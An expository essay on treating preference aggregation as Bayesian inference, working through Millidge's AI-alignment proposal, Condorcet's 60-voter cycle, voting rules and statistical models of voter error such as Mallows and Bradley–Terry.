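# Preference Aggregation as Bayesian Inference

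## The problem of combining preferences and the Bayesian proposal

Preference aggregation is the problem of reaching one decision for a group whose members want different things. It arises when a committee fills a job, an electorate chooses a president, or a company decides how its AI system should behave towards millions of people who disagree about that. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists study rules for making such decisions in a field called social choice theory. Most work in the field takes the members' preferences as given and looks for a rule that treats them fairly. An older approach treats votes as evidence. It assumes that some answers are better for the group than others and that each vote is an imperfect sign of which ones are better, so a good rule identifies the best answer from the votes as reliably as possible.

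In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a statistical version of the older approach for use in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. The group uses Bayes' rule, a standard formula for learning from data, to infer a hidden quantity from the votes. It then chooses an action based on this inference, typically the one with the lowest expected loss.

### Votes and the rules for counting them

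The options a group chooses among are called alternatives, usually written a, b and c. Each voter ranks all of them without ties, and "abc" stands for a vote that puts a first, b second and c third. A profile is the full list of votes, one per voter. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, defines a voting rule as a function that takes any profile and returns a winner, or several winners in case of a tie. Even with three voters and two alternatives, there are eight possible profiles, each with three possible results (a, b or a tie), so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules.

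With only two alternatives, there is a strong case for simple majority rule. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for an odd number of voters, it is the only rule that always returns a single winner, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike and never makes a winner lose because a voter switched to it. This case does not extend to three or more alternatives, because "the one with the most support" can then mean several things.

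Plurality, the rule in most everyday elections, counts only first places. The Borda count uses each voter's whole ranking. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and engineer, presented it to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770. With three alternatives, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none, and the alternative with the most points wins. Another method compares the alternatives two at a time by majority vote. An alternative that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the mathematician and political philosopher who argued in 1785 that such an alternative should be elected.

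### Sixty votes that run in a circle

Condorcet also knew that there may be no such alternative. Barnett, in *The French Connection*, translates the passage of his *Essai* in which he builds a case with 60 voters, and his description amounts to this profile:

| Number of voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 23 | abc |
| 17 | bca |
| 2 | bac |
| 10 | cab |
| 8 | cba |

In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young (1994) lets a stand for hiring more police, b for longer prison sentences and c for training programmes for ex-convicts. The voters are trying to judge which policy cuts crime most per dollar.

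The 23 abc voters and the 10 cab voters place a above b, so a beats b by 33 to 27. Everyone whose first choice is a or b places b above c, so b beats c by 42 to 18. The 17 bca, 10 cab and 8 cba voters place c above a, so c beats a by 35 to 25. The group therefore prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, although no single voter's preferences are circular. Whichever alternative wins, a majority would have preferred another.

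Plurality and the Borda count still produce winners, but different ones. Plurality elects a, which has 23 first places to b's 19 and c's 18. Under the Borda count, an alternative earns one point each time a voter ranks it above another, so its score is the sum of its head-to-head votes. Alternative a gets 33 + 25 = 58 points, b gets 27 + 42 = 69 and c gets 18 + 35 = 53, so the Borda count elects b.

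The plurality result looks weaker still beside an example that Condorcet had given a few pages earlier. As Barnett recounts it, there are again 60 voters, and the first places again split 23, 19 and 18, but now the 23 vote acb, the 19 vote bca, and the 18 divide into 16 who vote cba and 2 who vote cab. Here c beats a by 37 to 23 and b by 41 to 19, so it is the Condorcet winner even though it has the fewest first places. Plurality gives the same result for this electorate as for the circular one, because the two differ only in their second and third places.

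The Borda count does use those places, but Condorcet thought it used them wrongly. In his example, 81 voters rank three candidates, Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, which makes him the Condorcet winner, yet Paul gets 109 Borda points to Peter's 101 because he beats Jack by a larger margin. Condorcet objected that votes about Jack should not decide between Peter and Paul. Borda's defenders can answer that the size of a victory over a third candidate is information too. Settling this disagreement requires an account of what the votes are for.

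### Bayes' rule

Given such an account, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some data (the posterior). We multiply the probability of the hypothesis before the data (the prior) by the probability of those data if the hypothesis were true (the likelihood). We do the same for each rival hypothesis, then divide each product by their total so that the posterior probabilities add up to one.

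Grossi works through a small example in which three voters choose between a and b, one of which is better. Each voter independently has a two-thirds chance of judging correctly, and before the vote a and b are equally likely to be the better option. Two voters rank a above b, and the third ranks b above a. If a is better, the probability of these votes is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. If b is better, it is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior probability that a is better is 4/(4 + 2), or two-thirds. A single vote for a would give the same posterior, because the vote for b cancels one of the two votes for a.

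A different prior would change the answer. Suppose the group had good reason, before anyone voted, to put the probability that a is better at only one in five. The two products are then 0.2 × 4/27 and 0.8 × 2/27, and the posterior for a is one-third, so b is still more likely to be better even though two of the three voters chose a.

Larger groups can be much more informative, even when the individual voters are less reliable. In an example of Young's, 100 people divide 55 to 45 in favour of a, and each of them is right only 60 per cent of the time. Opposing votes cancel in pairs, so only the margin of ten affects the posterior. The observed votes are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable if a is better as if b is better. With equal priors, the posterior probability that a is better is 0.983.

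The probability of the votes given the truth is easily confused with the probability of the truth given the votes, and Young himself confuses them a page later. He imagines twelve jurors, each right 60 per cent of the time, who all vote to convict. Assuming that guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, he puts the chance that the defendant is innocent at less than one in fifty thousand. But that figure matches 0.4¹², which is the probability of twelve votes to convict *if* the defendant is innocent. Twelve votes to convict are also fairly improbable if she is guilty (0.6¹², about one in 460). Applying Bayes' rule to the two probabilities gives a posterior probability of innocence of about one in 131.

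### Millidge's proposal

Millidge comes to preference aggregation through AI alignment. Suppose that engineers could build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, and that it made all its decisions by maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how good it is. Alignment researchers call the problem of choosing that function the outer alignment problem. For a system that acts on behalf of many people, this includes the whole problem of preference aggregation, because the people disagree and the system needs one objective. Democracies reduce the same difficulty by supplementing the vote with constitutional rights, independent courts and elected representatives. According to Millidge, theoretical work on alignment has mostly discussed "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought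 longer, which he finds vaguely defined.

His suggestion is that the mathematics needed already exists. Assume that there is an optimal distribution of preferences over outcomes or policies, and call it U*. (Whether there is any such thing is a matter of dispute.) Let V stand for all the votes together. Then

p(U* | V) ∝ p(V | U*) · p(U*)

where the bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". This is Bayes' rule with the final division left out. In Millidge's notation each vote is itself a set of probabilities spread over the outcomes. A ranking such as abc carries less detail, but it can enter the formula in the same way. The procedure has four parts.

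The likelihood, p(V | U*), models how people vote by giving the probability of every possible set of votes V for each possible value of the hidden quantity U*. In the simplest version, each vote is U* plus random error, and for several simple kinds of error the most probable answer is the one with the most votes. The model can also allow for several groups of voters with different values. Millidge makes the usual assumption that the votes are independent given U*, so their probabilities multiply. He concedes that this is false in general, but argues that every existing voting scheme tacitly relies on it and that people regard practices that violate it, such as vote-buying, as abuses.

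The prior, p(U*), represents what the group is willing to assume before seeing any votes. Commitments that should not depend on turnout fit naturally here. If a set of preferences would violate certain rights, the system's designers can give it an extremely low prior probability, so that only overwhelming evidence would make it probable.

Bayesian inference combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior. Millidge adds an optional step for designers who want more than a strong presumption. They can replace the posterior with the closest distribution that satisfies a hard constraint, such as a ban on breaching any right on a given list. They can also penalise distributions that concentrate too heavily on one answer.

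The inference produces a set of probabilities, so the last part of the proposal is a rule for turning them into a decision. The rule might pick the most probable option, as Millidge thinks ordinary elections in effect do. It might draw an option at random according to the probabilities. Or it might use a loss function, which assigns a number to how bad each decision would be under each value of U*, and pick the decision with the lowest expected loss.

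The four parts do not determine who should win the 60-vote election until somebody fills them in. Millidge claims that doing so makes every assumption explicit, so people can inspect and dispute it, whereas the assumptions built into a rule like plurality stay hidden.

### Where the idea comes from

Much of this is old. Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785 applied probability theory to group decisions made by voting. According to the Mathematical Association of America, its aim was to make the outcome of a vote as likely as possible to be correct. For a jury, that meant convicting the guilty and freeing the innocent, and for an election it meant choosing the candidate or law that best served the common good. Condorcet assumed that voters were giving an honest opinion about the common good, not only pressing their own interests. When majorities were circular, he proposed dropping the propositions with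 the least support. In the 60-vote profile, the weakest majority is the 33 to 27 for a over b. Removing it leaves b over c and c over a, which gives the ranking bca. With more than three alternatives, his instructions are so hard to follow that the nineteenth-century mathematician Isaac Todhunter called their obscurity and self-contradiction "without any parallel".

Two centuries later, *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) showed that Condorcet's reasoning leads to a statistically correct method, already known as the Kemeny rule, for finding the most likely ranking. Young also corrected Condorcet by showing that a Condorcet winner is not always the alternative most likely to be best, and that Borda's count sometimes gives a better estimate. Most economists of Young's day did not share Condorcet's view of voting as a way to combine information. As *Optimal Voting Rules* (Young, 1995)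 explains, modern theory after Kenneth Arrow treats it as a way to combine diverse values.

Computer scientists later took up the idea. In 2005 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm reversed the argument by starting from familiar voting rules and asking whether each one picks the most likely answer under some model of voters' errors. Plurality and the Borda count both do, under different models, so the disagreement over whether a or b should win the 60-vote election can be restated as a disagreement about which model describes voters' errors. Hossein Azari Soufiani, David Parkes and Lirong Xia completed the approach in 2014 by defining voting rules that start from a prior and minimise expected loss, which is very nearly the procedure Millidge later recommended for AI.

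To run that procedure on the 60 votes, one must first decide what the votes are evidence of, since a model of error requires a truth that voters can be wrong about. One must then choose a model of how people vote, with or without groups that hold different values, followed by the prior and any constraints, and finally the loss function that turns the posterior into a decision. Only a finished rule can be tested against the standard problems of social choice. These are Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of ranking three or more alternatives can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and voters' incentive to misreport what they think. Groups whose members differ in their beliefs as well as their values pose a further difficulty. So do the reward models used in current AI training, which developers fit to large numbers of human comparisons and which already combine many people's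 preferences into a single score.

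## Deciding what the votes are evidence of

Bayes' rule applies to any hidden quantity, so a group has to say what it is trying to learn before it can treat a vote as evidence. The same ballots can support opposite decisions depending on that choice. Suppose that 100 people vote on whether to adopt a proposal, A, or leave things as they are, B, and that A wins by 60 to 40. If one option is better and each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of recognising it, then with equal priors and a margin of 20 votes, the odds that A is better are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Suppose instead that people voted for whatever suited them, and that each of A's 60 supporters would gain 1 from it while each of its 40 opponents would lose 2. The gains total 60 and the losses 80, so B is better for the group's total welfare.

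### A correct answer that voters see imperfectly

The first calculation is based on the older view that votes are imperfect signs of a right answer. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) think this view is especially sensible for tasks such as selecting documents.

The main argument for it is a result now known as the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, choose between two options, and each is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is greater than one-half, the probability that the majority is right rises with n and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, a single voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three 65 per cent, a majority of eleven 75 per cent and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. This happens because the share of correct votes has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. The variance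 shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the share settles close to p, which is above one-half. The theorem therefore gives a group a reason to trust a majority, beyond the fairness of counting everyone equally. If p is below one-half, however, the probability that the majority is right falls towards 0 as n grows. With p = 0.4, a majority of 101 is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

Voters' independence matters as much as their competence. If all 101 voters take their opinion from one newspaper, and the newspaper is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right only 60 per cent of the time. In *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, Pivato (2011) considers the assumption of independence highly unrealistic, because voters often draw on common sources and discuss the question with one another.

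If votes are evidence, the votes of better judges should also count for more. Young imagines a central bank where five members vote on whether to raise interest rates. Two have been right 90 per cent of the time and three only 60 per cent. The best rule gives each member's vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of the time that member has been right. A vote from one of the two better judges then counts about 5.4 times as much as a vote from one of the other three. The two better judges can outvote the other three, and either of them can win with the support of any two of the three.

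Many people would accept this for a central bank but reject it for a general election. Their worry is that if political questions have correct answers, the argument for giving power to a wise elite seems hard to resist. The philosopher David Estlund takes up this worry in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. He believes that a view he calls epistemic proceduralism can answer it, and he holds that democracy's value comes partly from applying intelligence to what should be done.

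A group that accepts the truth reading must still decide whether a correct answer is the single best alternative or the full ranking, which affects which voting rules make sense. Under the single transferable vote, the alternative with the fewest first places drops out and its votes pass to the next choice on each ballot, until one alternative remains. In the 60-vote election, c drops out, ten of its votes pass to a and eight to b, and a wins by 33 to 27. Conitzer and Sandholm construct a model of voters' errors under which this method finds the most likely ranking. They also prove that no model with independent, identically distributed errors makes the method's winner the most likely best alternative in every election.

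### Disagreement that is not error

The truth reading suits people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Young's examples are central bankers who all want growth, company directors who all want profit, and the voters in his crime-policy version of the 60-vote election. But suppose the 18 voters who put training programmes first do so because they think harsher punishment is wrong, whatever it does to the crime rate. They would fill in the same ballots, but those ballots would no longer be estimates about crime, and being outnumbered by the other 42 voters would not show that the 18 were mistaken.

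This is the main objection to treating votes as data about one shared truth. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a rival view in which preferences are idiosyncratic, there is no sense in modelling where they came from, and the purpose of a vote is to find the compromise that maximises the voters' combined welfare. Young calls this approach "relativist" and Condorcet's "rationalist".

The objection becomes stronger as the electorate grows. If the vote is 600 to 400 instead of 60 to 40, the odds in favour of A rise from 3,300:1 to 1.5²⁰⁰:1, a number with 36 digits. That is reasonable if 1,000 people have independently examined a question of fact. But if the 400 simply want something else, the larger vote gives no more reason to think them mistaken, and the balance of welfare (600 gained, 800 lost) stays in the same proportion. Applying an error model to a difference in values would make a group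 almost certain that its minority is wrong merely because the group is large.

One reply is to change the question on the ballot. If voters must say which option would do the most good for everybody together, total welfare becomes the truth they are estimating. In the example, a supporter of A who knew the stakes would vote against it, although she would gain from it herself. Condorcet assumed something close to this when he took votes to be honest opinions about the common good. This is demanding because voters must set their own interests aside and know roughly what is at stake for other people, and a group cannot easily check that they have done either.

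Another reply is to keep the error model but assume several truths, one for each set of voters with shared values, and decide later how to weigh those sets. Young's own reply is that the two approaches "are not incompatible", because under suitable conditions they lead to the same method. His argument depends on what a group's "best" preference could be if there is no fact for it to match, and that question is also the main difficulty in interpreting Millidge's hidden quantity.

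### What an optimal preference could be

Millidge does not say what makes his hidden quantity, U*, optimal.

He might mean that people's values can be right or wrong, so that votes are evidence of what the group ought to want. The jury theorem would then apply to ethics as it does to interest rates, but nobody can measure how reliable the voters are. Young's central bank can compare its members' past votes with later inflation. Moral questions have no such record, and the votes alone don't show how reliable the voters are. A 60–40 split is just as probable if A is right and voters are correct 60 per cent of the time as if B is right and they are correct 40 per cent of the time. We can only tell these cases apart by assuming that people do better than chance.

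The same problem affects attempts to learn one person's values from her behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even favouring simpler explanations does not rule out the hypothesis that people systematically act against what they want.

A more modest interpretation treats U* as the centre of the group's actual preferences, without claiming that the centre is true. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed this for rankings in 1959. He measured the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs of alternatives that they order differently, then looked for the ranking that best averages the votes. One candidate is the median, the ranking with the smallest total distance from all the votes. In the 60-vote election, the median is bca, with a total distance of 76, and abc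 comes next with 80. The Kemeny rule chooses the median, which is also the most likely ranking under Condorcet's error model. A group that rejects the idea of a correct ranking can therefore do the same calculation and describe the result as a compromise.

This answers part of the objection, but a compromise does not come with a probability of being right, so the group can no longer use the figure of 3,300 to 1 or anything that depends on it. The group also has to decide what "centre" means, which it cannot do from the votes alone. In another of Young's examples, 41 people vote as follows: 21 abc, 5 bca, 4 cab and 11 cba. The median is abc, whose total distance from the votes is 51, against 60 for bac. But a statistician might equally use the mean, which minimises the sum of the squared distances, and then bac wins with 106 against 135. Young prefers the median because squaring gives extra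 influence to voters far from everyone else. Here the 11 cba voters push b above a, largely because their first choice, c, is unpopular with the rest. His argument is persuasive, but it concerns what makes a compromise fair and would not apply if the votes were simply measurements of something.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences of any kind are the right target. They argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so combining the preferences may fail to track what is valuable, what makes people better off or what is morally acceptable. They would have AI systems follow standards that the people affected have agreed on for each role a system plays. They also complain that current methods confuse judgements about a particular standard with overall preferences. The Bayesian proposal could address this by asking people about particular standards. An answer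 to "is this reply honest?" is evidence about something more definite than an answer to "which reply do you prefer?", so there is a better case for treating disagreement as error.

### Adding up the voters' own utilities

The group can also treat the votes as evidence of each voter's utilities instead of a single shared quantity. A voter's utility for an alternative is a number for how good it would be for her, and the group aims to choose the alternative with the highest total. In the 60-vote election, the hidden quantity is then a list of 180 numbers, one for each voter and alternative.

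Here a vote need not contain any error. A vote of abc correctly shows that a is worth more to the voter than b, and b more than c, but not how much more. To estimate the missing amounts, the group makes an assumption about how utilities vary. Because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, the group can replace each place on each ballot with the utility a voter is expected to get from an alternative ranked there, and add up the results.

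Suppose every utility is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each voter's three utilities divide that interval into four gaps of equal average length, so on average they lie at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A first place is therefore worth 0.75, a second place 0.5 and a last place 0.25. Alternative a has 23 first places, 12 second and 25 last, for a total of 29.5. By the same method b gets 32.25 and c gets 28.25, so b wins. The three values are evenly spaced, as Borda points are, so under these assumptions no other rule that uses only the rankings can give a higher expected total utility than the Borda count.

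Other assumptions favour other rules. If a last place is worth 0, a first place 1 and a second place some value t from 0 to 1, the scores are 23 + 12t for a, 19 + 31t for b and 18 + 17t for c. Then b wins if t is more than 4/19, or about 0.21, and a wins if it is less. If people get nothing from any alternative except their favourite, t is zero, plurality is optimal and a wins.

Alternative a can also win in less extreme cases. Suppose most alternatives are worth little to most people and a few are worth a great deal, so that the chance of a utility above x is 1/x² for any x of at least 1. The expected utilities by rank are then 3.2, 1.6 and 1.2, so t is 0.2 and a wins very narrowly.

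| Assumption about utilities | Value of first, second and last place | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 29.5 | 32.25 | 28.25 |
| A few very large values | 3.2, 1.6, 1.2 | 122.8 | 122.4 | 114.8 |
| Only first choices matter | 1, 0, 0 | 23 | 19 | 18 |

All three rows assume that the voters have similar amounts at stake, which rankings can't show. If the utilities of the 18 voters who put c first ran evenly from 0 to 2, while everyone else's still ran from 0 to 1, the totals would be 36.5 for a, 38.75 for b and 41.75 for c, so c would win with the same ballots. A group may reasonably decide to treat everyone's stakes as equal because that is fair, but it is then making a rule about how people should count rather than estimating their welfare.

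Voters could instead report numbers. If the 100 people in the opening example had written down their gains and losses, the reports about A would have summed to −20 and the group would have rejected it. Pivato shows that adding up such reports can also make sense on the truth reading. In his model, each alternative has one true utility, the same for everybody, and each voter reports it with random error. The alternative with the highest total is then the best choice under one main condition, that a higher total always means a higher expected true utility.

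That condition is weak. It holds if the true utilities and the errors both follow normal distributions (bell curves), and it still holds if voters round their reports to a few grades, or even to "approve" and "disapprove". It can also hold when the reports are badly biased.

So a utilitarian and a believer in correct answers may add up the same numbers and agree on the winner. But when voters differ in reliability, the believer in correct answers should give less weight to the reports of poor judges, while the utilitarian has no reason to discount a person's loss because she is a poor judge of policy.

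### Whether aggregation is the same problem as inference

Millidge claims that preference aggregation and Bayesian inference are "essentially isomorphic". Voting rules and statistical models are not isomorphic in the strict mathematical sense, which requires their parts to match one to one and the relations between the parts to carry over.

Some rules correspond to no reasonable model. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of the Bucklin rule, which counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until some candidate has the support of more than half the voters. They describe a group of three voters and a group of four that each elect a under this rule, but elect b when they vote together. Inference from independent votes with equal priors cannot produce this result, because two bodies of evidence that each favour a must also favour it when combined. According to Pivato,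 a rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike fits some model of independent errors if and only if it meets two conditions. First, if two groups have winners in common when they vote separately, exactly those winners must win when the groups vote together. Second, if one group is large enough compared with another, the larger group's choice must prevail, and the smaller group can at most break ties.

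Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if votes need not be independent, every voting rule returns the most likely answer under some model. That model gives zero probability to every list of votes for which the rule would return the wrong answer. Even a rule that elects the alternative most voters rank last qualifies, so without independence, the fact that a rule can be described as inference is no reason to use it.

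Many different models can also lead to the same rule. Pivato shows that the Borda count gives the best guess whether voters are barely better than random or almost infallible. A group can therefore know that Borda is the right rule without knowing how confident to be in the winner.

Other familiar rules need strange assumptions. Suppose 500 voters each estimate a number between −1 and 1, and the group adopts the median estimate. Suppose also that an estimate one unit from the truth is a hundredth as likely as a correct one. Pivato calculates a prior under which the median is the most probable value. This prior is so narrow that the group would have to be roughly 95 per cent sure, before anyone voted, that the answer lay within 0.2 of zero. The prior would also have to become narrower as more people voted, though a prior is supposed to describe what the group believed before the vote.

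Pivato thinks one should first describe the problem that the voters face and then derive a rule, which may be unfamiliar, rather than start with a familiar rule and look for a model that justifies it. Millidge's procedure follows this order, so the awkward cases count more against his claim about existing rules than against his proposal. Two of Pivato's other criticisms still apply to the procedure. It needs a fairly exact account of how voters err, which may not be available, and probabilities may be the wrong tool for some questions.

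The parallel between expected utility and total welfare is mathematically closer than the one between voting rules and error models. A person unsure which state of the world she is in can judge an action by its expected utility, Σ p(s)·U(a, s), which adds up the utility of action a in each state s, weighted by that state's probability. A group can judge an action by its total welfare, Σ w(i)·uᵢ(a), which adds up its utility to each member i, weighted by how much that member counts. The two formulas have the same form, with people in place of states. The essay *Complete Class* uses this resemblance to derive a version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi from a theorem in statistics. The statistical theorem is, roughly, that any decision method not outdone by another in every state maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up the utilities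 of people who share the same beliefs.

This supports Millidge's comparison, but the weights in the two formulas mean different things. A state of the world loses weight when evidence shows it is improbable, but learning from data gives no reason to reduce a group member's weight, because no evidence could show that a member is improbable. Dietrich (2021) finds a related difference in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*. To be fully rational by Bayesian standards, a group has to combine its members' values by weighted averaging and their beliefs by a kind of weighted multiplication.

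Suppose that the group in the opening example already knows that A would give 60 people a gain of 1 and 40 people a loss of 2. No further vote could change the posterior, but the members still have to decide whether to adopt A. Someone who wants the highest total welfare will reject it, while someone who wants as many people as possible to gain will accept it. In Millidge's procedure, they would settle this in the last step, through the loss function, so his framework can accommodate the question even though Bayes' rule does not answer it. If they instead define U* from the start as the right decision for the group, they can use inference to determine whether to adopt A, but they must first have weighed the gains of the 60 against the losses of the 40 to say what "right" means.

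## Choosing a model of how people vote

Once a group has decided what its votes are evidence of, it needs a likelihood, or model of how people vote. The group can then calculate how probable its votes would be under each possible truth and choose the truth that makes them most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and it picks the truth with the highest posterior probability if all the possible truths have equal prior probabilities. Every likelihood therefore produces a voting rule, and two groups with identical ballots can elect different winners if they disagree about how people make mistakes.

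### Mistakes about pairs of alternatives

The best-known model for rankings is named after the statistician Colin Mallows, who published it in 1957. Suppose that the hidden quantity is a correct ranking, r. Under the Mallows model, the probability that a voter submits the ranking v is

P(v | r) = φᵈ / Z

Here d is the number of pairs of alternatives that v and r order differently. The dispersion, φ, is a number between 0 and 1, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible votes add up to one. With three alternatives, Z = 1 + 2φ + 2φ² + φ³. If φ is 0.5 and the correct ranking is abc, a voter submits abc with probability 8/21, acb or bac with probability 4/21 each, bca or cab with probability 2/21 each, and cba with probability 1/21. As φ approaches 1, the probabilities of all six votes become equal, so a vote gives almost no information about the correct ranking.

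One way to derive this formula is to imagine a voter who compares the alternatives two at a time and judges each pair correctly with probability p. If her answers form a cycle, she discards them and starts again. Her votes then follow the Mallows model with φ = (1 − p)/p, so p = 2/3 corresponds to φ = 0.5. With three alternatives, she discards a set of answers with probability p(1 − p), which is 2/9 when p = 2/3. Condorcet's own model kept the cyclic answers, but Conitzer and Sandholm point out that this does not affect the maximum likelihood approach.

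To find the most likely ranking, we multiply the probabilities of the separate votes. For 60 votes the result is φᴰ / Z⁶⁰, where D is the total number of disagreements between r and all the votes. Z is the same for every r, and φ is less than one, so the probability is highest when D is lowest. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the lowest D.

Each of the 60 voters implicitly compares three pairs, which makes 180 comparisons. Young counts how many of them agree with each possible ranking:

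| Ranking | Comparisons that agree | Total | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| bca | 42 + 35 + 27 | 104 | 76 |
| abc | 33 + 42 + 25 | 100 | 80 |
| bac | 27 + 42 + 25 | 94 | 86 |
| cab | 35 + 33 + 18 | 86 | 94 |
| cba | 18 + 35 + 27 | 80 | 100 |
| acb | 25 + 33 + 18 | 76 | 104 |

The most likely ranking is bca for any φ between 0 and 1, but how much more likely it is depends heavily on φ. The votes are φ⁻⁴ times as probable under bca as under abc, which is 16 times if φ is 0.5 but only about 1.5 times if φ is 0.9.

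A group that needs only a winner may not care whether voters can order the losers. Pivato describes a model of Young's in which a voter recognises the best alternative with probability p whenever she compares it with another, but tosses a coin when she compares two others. Only comparisons that involve the best alternative are informative, and the alternative most likely to be the best is the one with the highest Borda count. In the 60-vote election that is again b, but Borda's ranking is bac and Kemeny's is bca, so the two models put different policies last.

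### Models in which some mistakes are easier than others

Under the Mallows model, a voter is as likely to swap the best two alternatives as the worst two, even if the best two are nearly equal and the third is dreadful. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by giving each alternative a positive strength, s. The probability that a voter prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = s(x) / (s(x) + s(y))

so an alternative with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three-quarters of the time, and two alternatives of similar strength are close to a coin toss.

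The Plackett–Luce model extends this to whole rankings. A voter fills first place by choosing among all the alternatives with probabilities proportional to their strengths, then fills second place from those that remain in the same way, and so on. If a, b and c have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the vote abc has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the vote cba has probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the 180 comparisons puts b first, a second and c third. This matches the Borda order, as it always does when every pair is compared equally often. AI developers fit the same model to human comparisons, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard methods of this kind implicitly combine raters who disagree by Borda count. The fitted strengths predict that b beats a by about 34 to 26, but a actually won 33 to 27. No choice of strengths can reproduce a circular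 majority, because if b is stronger than c and c is stronger than a, then b is stronger than a.

The winner also depends on how much of each voter's ranking the ballot records. The Plackett–Luce strengths that best fit the full rankings are about 0.297 for a, 0.425 for b and 0.278 for c, so b wins. If the ballots had recorded only first choices, the best-fitting strengths would have been proportional to 23, 19 and 18, and a would have won under the same model.

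### Which voting rules correspond to a model

Conitzer and Sandholm work in the other direction, from familiar voting rules to models. They consider only models in which votes are independent given the truth and every voter has the same error probabilities. For a given rule, they ask whether there is one of these models under which it always returns the most likely answer, first when the truth is a single best alternative and then when it is a full ranking.

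They prove that every scoring rule passes both tests. A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot, like plurality, the Borda count and the veto rule, which elects the alternative with the fewest last places. The proof for winners is short. Let the probability of a vote be proportional to 2 raised to the number of points that the vote gives to the truly best alternative. When we multiply the votes' probabilities, the points add up in the exponent, so the most likely winner is the alternative with the highest score. With three alternatives, this produces the following models:

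| Rule | Chance that a voter puts the best alternative first, second or last | What the 60 votes favour |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | a over b, by 2⁴ = 16 to 1 |
| Borda | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | b over a, by 2¹¹ = 2,048 to 1 |
| Veto | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | b over a or c, by 2¹⁵ = 32,768 to 1 |

The number 2 is arbitrary. Any larger number would leave the winners unchanged and make the group more confident in them. But the pattern of errors is a real assumption. Someone who defends plurality as a way of finding the truth has to accept the odd assumption that a voter who fails to put the best alternative first is just as likely to put it last as second.

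For full rankings, Conitzer and Sandholm use a different base for each alternative. With three alternatives, the probability of a vote is proportional to 3 raised to the points it gives the truly best alternative, times 2 raised to the points it gives the second best. The most likely ranking orders the alternatives by total score, because the product of the votes' probabilities is greatest when the largest base has the largest exponent.

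The single transferable vote passes only the test for rankings, and its model is stranger. If the true ranking is abc, a vote's probability is multiplied by k₂ if it places b above a, and by k₃ if it puts c first. Both numbers are below one, and k₃ is so much smaller than k₂ that the most likely ranking has to put the alternative with the fewest first places last. How much smaller k₃ must be depends on the size of the electorate. If k₂ is one-half, there are 60-vote elections in which the model and the voting method agree only if k₃ is below 1/32,768. With k₃ that small and abc as the true ranking, we would expect fewer than one vote with c first in a thousand elections of that size. Yet the method ranks Condorcet's 60 votes abc, and 18 of those voters put c first. The theorem shows that a model exists, but it is not a plausible account of these ballots.

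A simple lemma lies behind the negative results. Suppose that a rule returns the same outcome, s, for two separate sets of votes, V₁ and V₂. If the rule is a maximum likelihood rule, then for every rival outcome t,

P(V₁ | s) ≥ P(V₁ | t) and P(V₂ | s) ≥ P(V₂ | t).

Because the votes are independent, the probability of both sets together is the product of their separate probabilities. Multiplying the two inequalities gives

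P(V₁ and V₂ | s) ≥ P(V₁ and V₂ | t),

so s is still a most likely outcome when the sets are merged. If one set favours s over t by three to one and the other by two to one, together they favour it by six to one. A rule that drops s after the merger cannot be a maximum likelihood rule for any model of this kind.

Conitzer and Sandholm apply the lemma to the single transferable vote with two groups of 13 voters. In one group, three people vote cab, four abc and six bac. Alternative c drops out, its votes go to a, and a beats b by seven to six. In the other group, three vote bac, four acb and six cab, so b drops out and a beats c by seven to six. When the groups vote together, b and c have nine first places each and a has eight, so a drops out first. Therefore, no model with independent errors can explain the method's choice of winner. The example does not rule out such a model for full rankings,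 because the method ranked the alternatives abc in one group and acb in the other.

The same lemma eliminates the Bucklin, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs rules, for both winners and rankings. Copeland's rule scores an alternative by its head-to-head victories minus its defeats. The maximin rule elects the alternative whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. Ranked pairs accepts majority results from the largest to the smallest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. In the 60-vote election, it gives bca, the same ranking as the Kemeny rule. But with four alternatives, Conitzer and Sandholm find two sets of votes that each produce abcd under ranked pairs and together produce bcda, so a comes first in each set but last when they are combined. That is a serious fault in a method for pooling evidence, though perhaps a tolerable one in a method for finding a compromise.

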